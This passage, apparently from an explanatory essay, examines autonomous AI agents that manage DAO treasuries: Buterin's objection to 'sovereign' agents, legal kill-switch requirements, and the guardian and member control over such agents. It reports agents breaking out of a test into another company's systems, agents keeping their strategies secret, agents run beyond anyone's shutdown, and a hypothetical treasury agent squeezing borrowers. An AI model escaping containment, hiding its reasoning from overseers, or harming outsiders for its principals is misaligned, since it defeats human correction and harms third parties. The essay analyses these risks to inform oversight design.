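On 19 February, Buterin replied to Wen on X, objecting to lengthening the "feedback distance", by which he seems to have meant how far an AI system's actions are from a person who can see the results and correct them. He wrote that a longer distance now produces "slop" instead of solving people's problems, and that it will raise the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome" once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. ForkLog also reports his view that Ethereum exists to free people, not to create something that acts on its own while their lives stay the same or get worse.

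Buterin also objected to the word "sovereign". CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* explains that Automaton relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so its agents depended on the kind of central companies that Ethereum's supporters try to avoid. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* likewise says that attaching a wallet to such a model does not decentralise it.

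The dependence that Buterin criticised was also the most practical way to switch the agents off. If Wen answered the second complaint by moving them to downloaded models on servers that no company controlled, they would be harder to stop, which would strengthen the first complaint.

In an interview published the same day, Wen gave a defence relevant to the objection, though the published summary does not mention Buterin. He expects agents to outnumber people eventually, as the cost of running models falls. He argued that it is therefore safer to build them in the open, where people can watch how they develop, than to let them be developed in private. Wei Dai of the investment firm 1kx, whom Nancy quotes, similarly thinks that telling people not to build such agents is futile and that developers should shape the platforms the agents run on.

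Open code helps outsiders notice problems, but they also need a way to correct them. The openness was also incomplete. Wen would not say much about which strategies were making money, because agents that found a profitable one had reason to keep it secret. The third law tells them to guard their reasoning and strategy against manipulation. Wei Dai's argument is better, because a platform can have limits and a stop function that its agents can't remove.

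Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* distinguishes rogue agents from sovereign ones. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They were rogue but not sovereign, because their model was still running on OpenAI's computers, where someone could have shut it down. The essay predicts that some agents will soon run where nobody can shut them down, and that alignment, the effort to give AI systems safe goals, will not solve the problem because nobody can impose it on every developer.

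A DAO can't prevent strangers from launching such agents, but it can refuse to employ one. It can do this and still keep its code immutable, as the first position requires, because a treasury contract that nobody can upgrade can still contain a function that lets the members remove the agent's key.

### What the law can require of an override holder

Courts and regulators can give orders to anyone able to act, as the disputes over Oasis and the Kelp thieves' ether showed. A court might therefore order a guardian's key holders to pause the treasury, or forbid them to lift a pause.

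Giving up a power completely can change the legal position. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a US appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction Tornado Cash's immutable contracts as property, because nobody could own or control them. Passing the power to token holders is much less effective. The founders of the trading platform that became Ooki handed control to a DAO, and in 2023 a federal court entered judgment against the DAO itself. Neither case settled whether a guardian who can only pause a contract controls it.

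Members of a DAO may also be personally liable. Axelsen and colleagues explain that most legal systems may treat an unregistered DAO as a partnership, in which each member can owe all of its debts. Many DAOs therefore set up a legal wrapper, a company or similar body that protects the members but also gives a court an obvious place to send an order.

Governments can stop a DAO's agent without acting against the DAO itself. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, as Perez recounts. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July. Any treasury agent that depended on one of those models would have stopped working for more than two weeks, whatever the DAO's members wanted.

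Few laws deal directly with stopping AI. Only seven of the forty laws, standards and policies that Perez examined contain binding requirements. The best known is the EU AI Act's requirement for a "stop" button or similar procedure, one of the high-risk obligations the EU has postponed. Congress has passed no general law on stopping AI, although a member introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. American states mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks.

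The EU's Data Act came closest to requiring an override in smart contracts themselves. A rule that took effect in September 2025 required contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements to include a safe way to interrupt or terminate them. It covered only those contracts, so it would not have applied to a treasury that lends money. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting the rule.

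### Human control and community control

An agent can be under human control without being under the control of the DAO's members, and even when the members do control it, it can still do harm. Suppose the treasury agent waits until borrowers in a small lending market can't easily repay, then withdraws most of the treasury's deposit to drive up the interest rate on the rest. The treasury earns more because the borrowers pay more, and the members are delighted with the result.

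The guardian could pause the agent out of concern for the borrowers, but the members could vote to restart it, and five days later it would be squeezing the borrowers again. Humans would have made every important decision, but the borrowers would be no better off because they have no vote in the DAO.

| Situation | Do people decide? | Do the members decide? |
|---|---|---|
| The guardian pauses an agent that the members want to keep | Yes | Not until they lift the pause |
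| The members restart an agent that harms outsiders | Yes | Yes |
| AI agents cast most of the votes and nobody checks them | No | Only formally |
| A model company cuts off the agent | Yes | No |

A DAO that wants its members to have the final say should make it hard for a council to block them. Arbitrum's council needs nine of twelve signatures to veto an upgrade that the members have approved, so four council members can let the upgrade through by not signing. L2BEAT points out that these four need not oppose the veto openly, because outsiders can't tell whether a member who didn't sign disagreed or was away. Token holders can therefore protect their decisions by electing a minority of the council.

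The same arrangement would make it harder for a council to stop a harmful agent that the members support. The DAO could require fewer signatures for a veto, but that would also give the key holders more power over harmless decisions. It could also appoint some guardians from outside, such as someone chosen by the markets where the agent lends, and let them extend a pause once, by two weeks, while the two sides negotiate. If the members still wanted the agent back, the borrowers would have to rely on people the DAO doesn't control. The lending market's own guardian could change the market's rules so that sudden withdrawals raise the rate less sharply, and a court could order the treasury's key holders to keep the agent paused.
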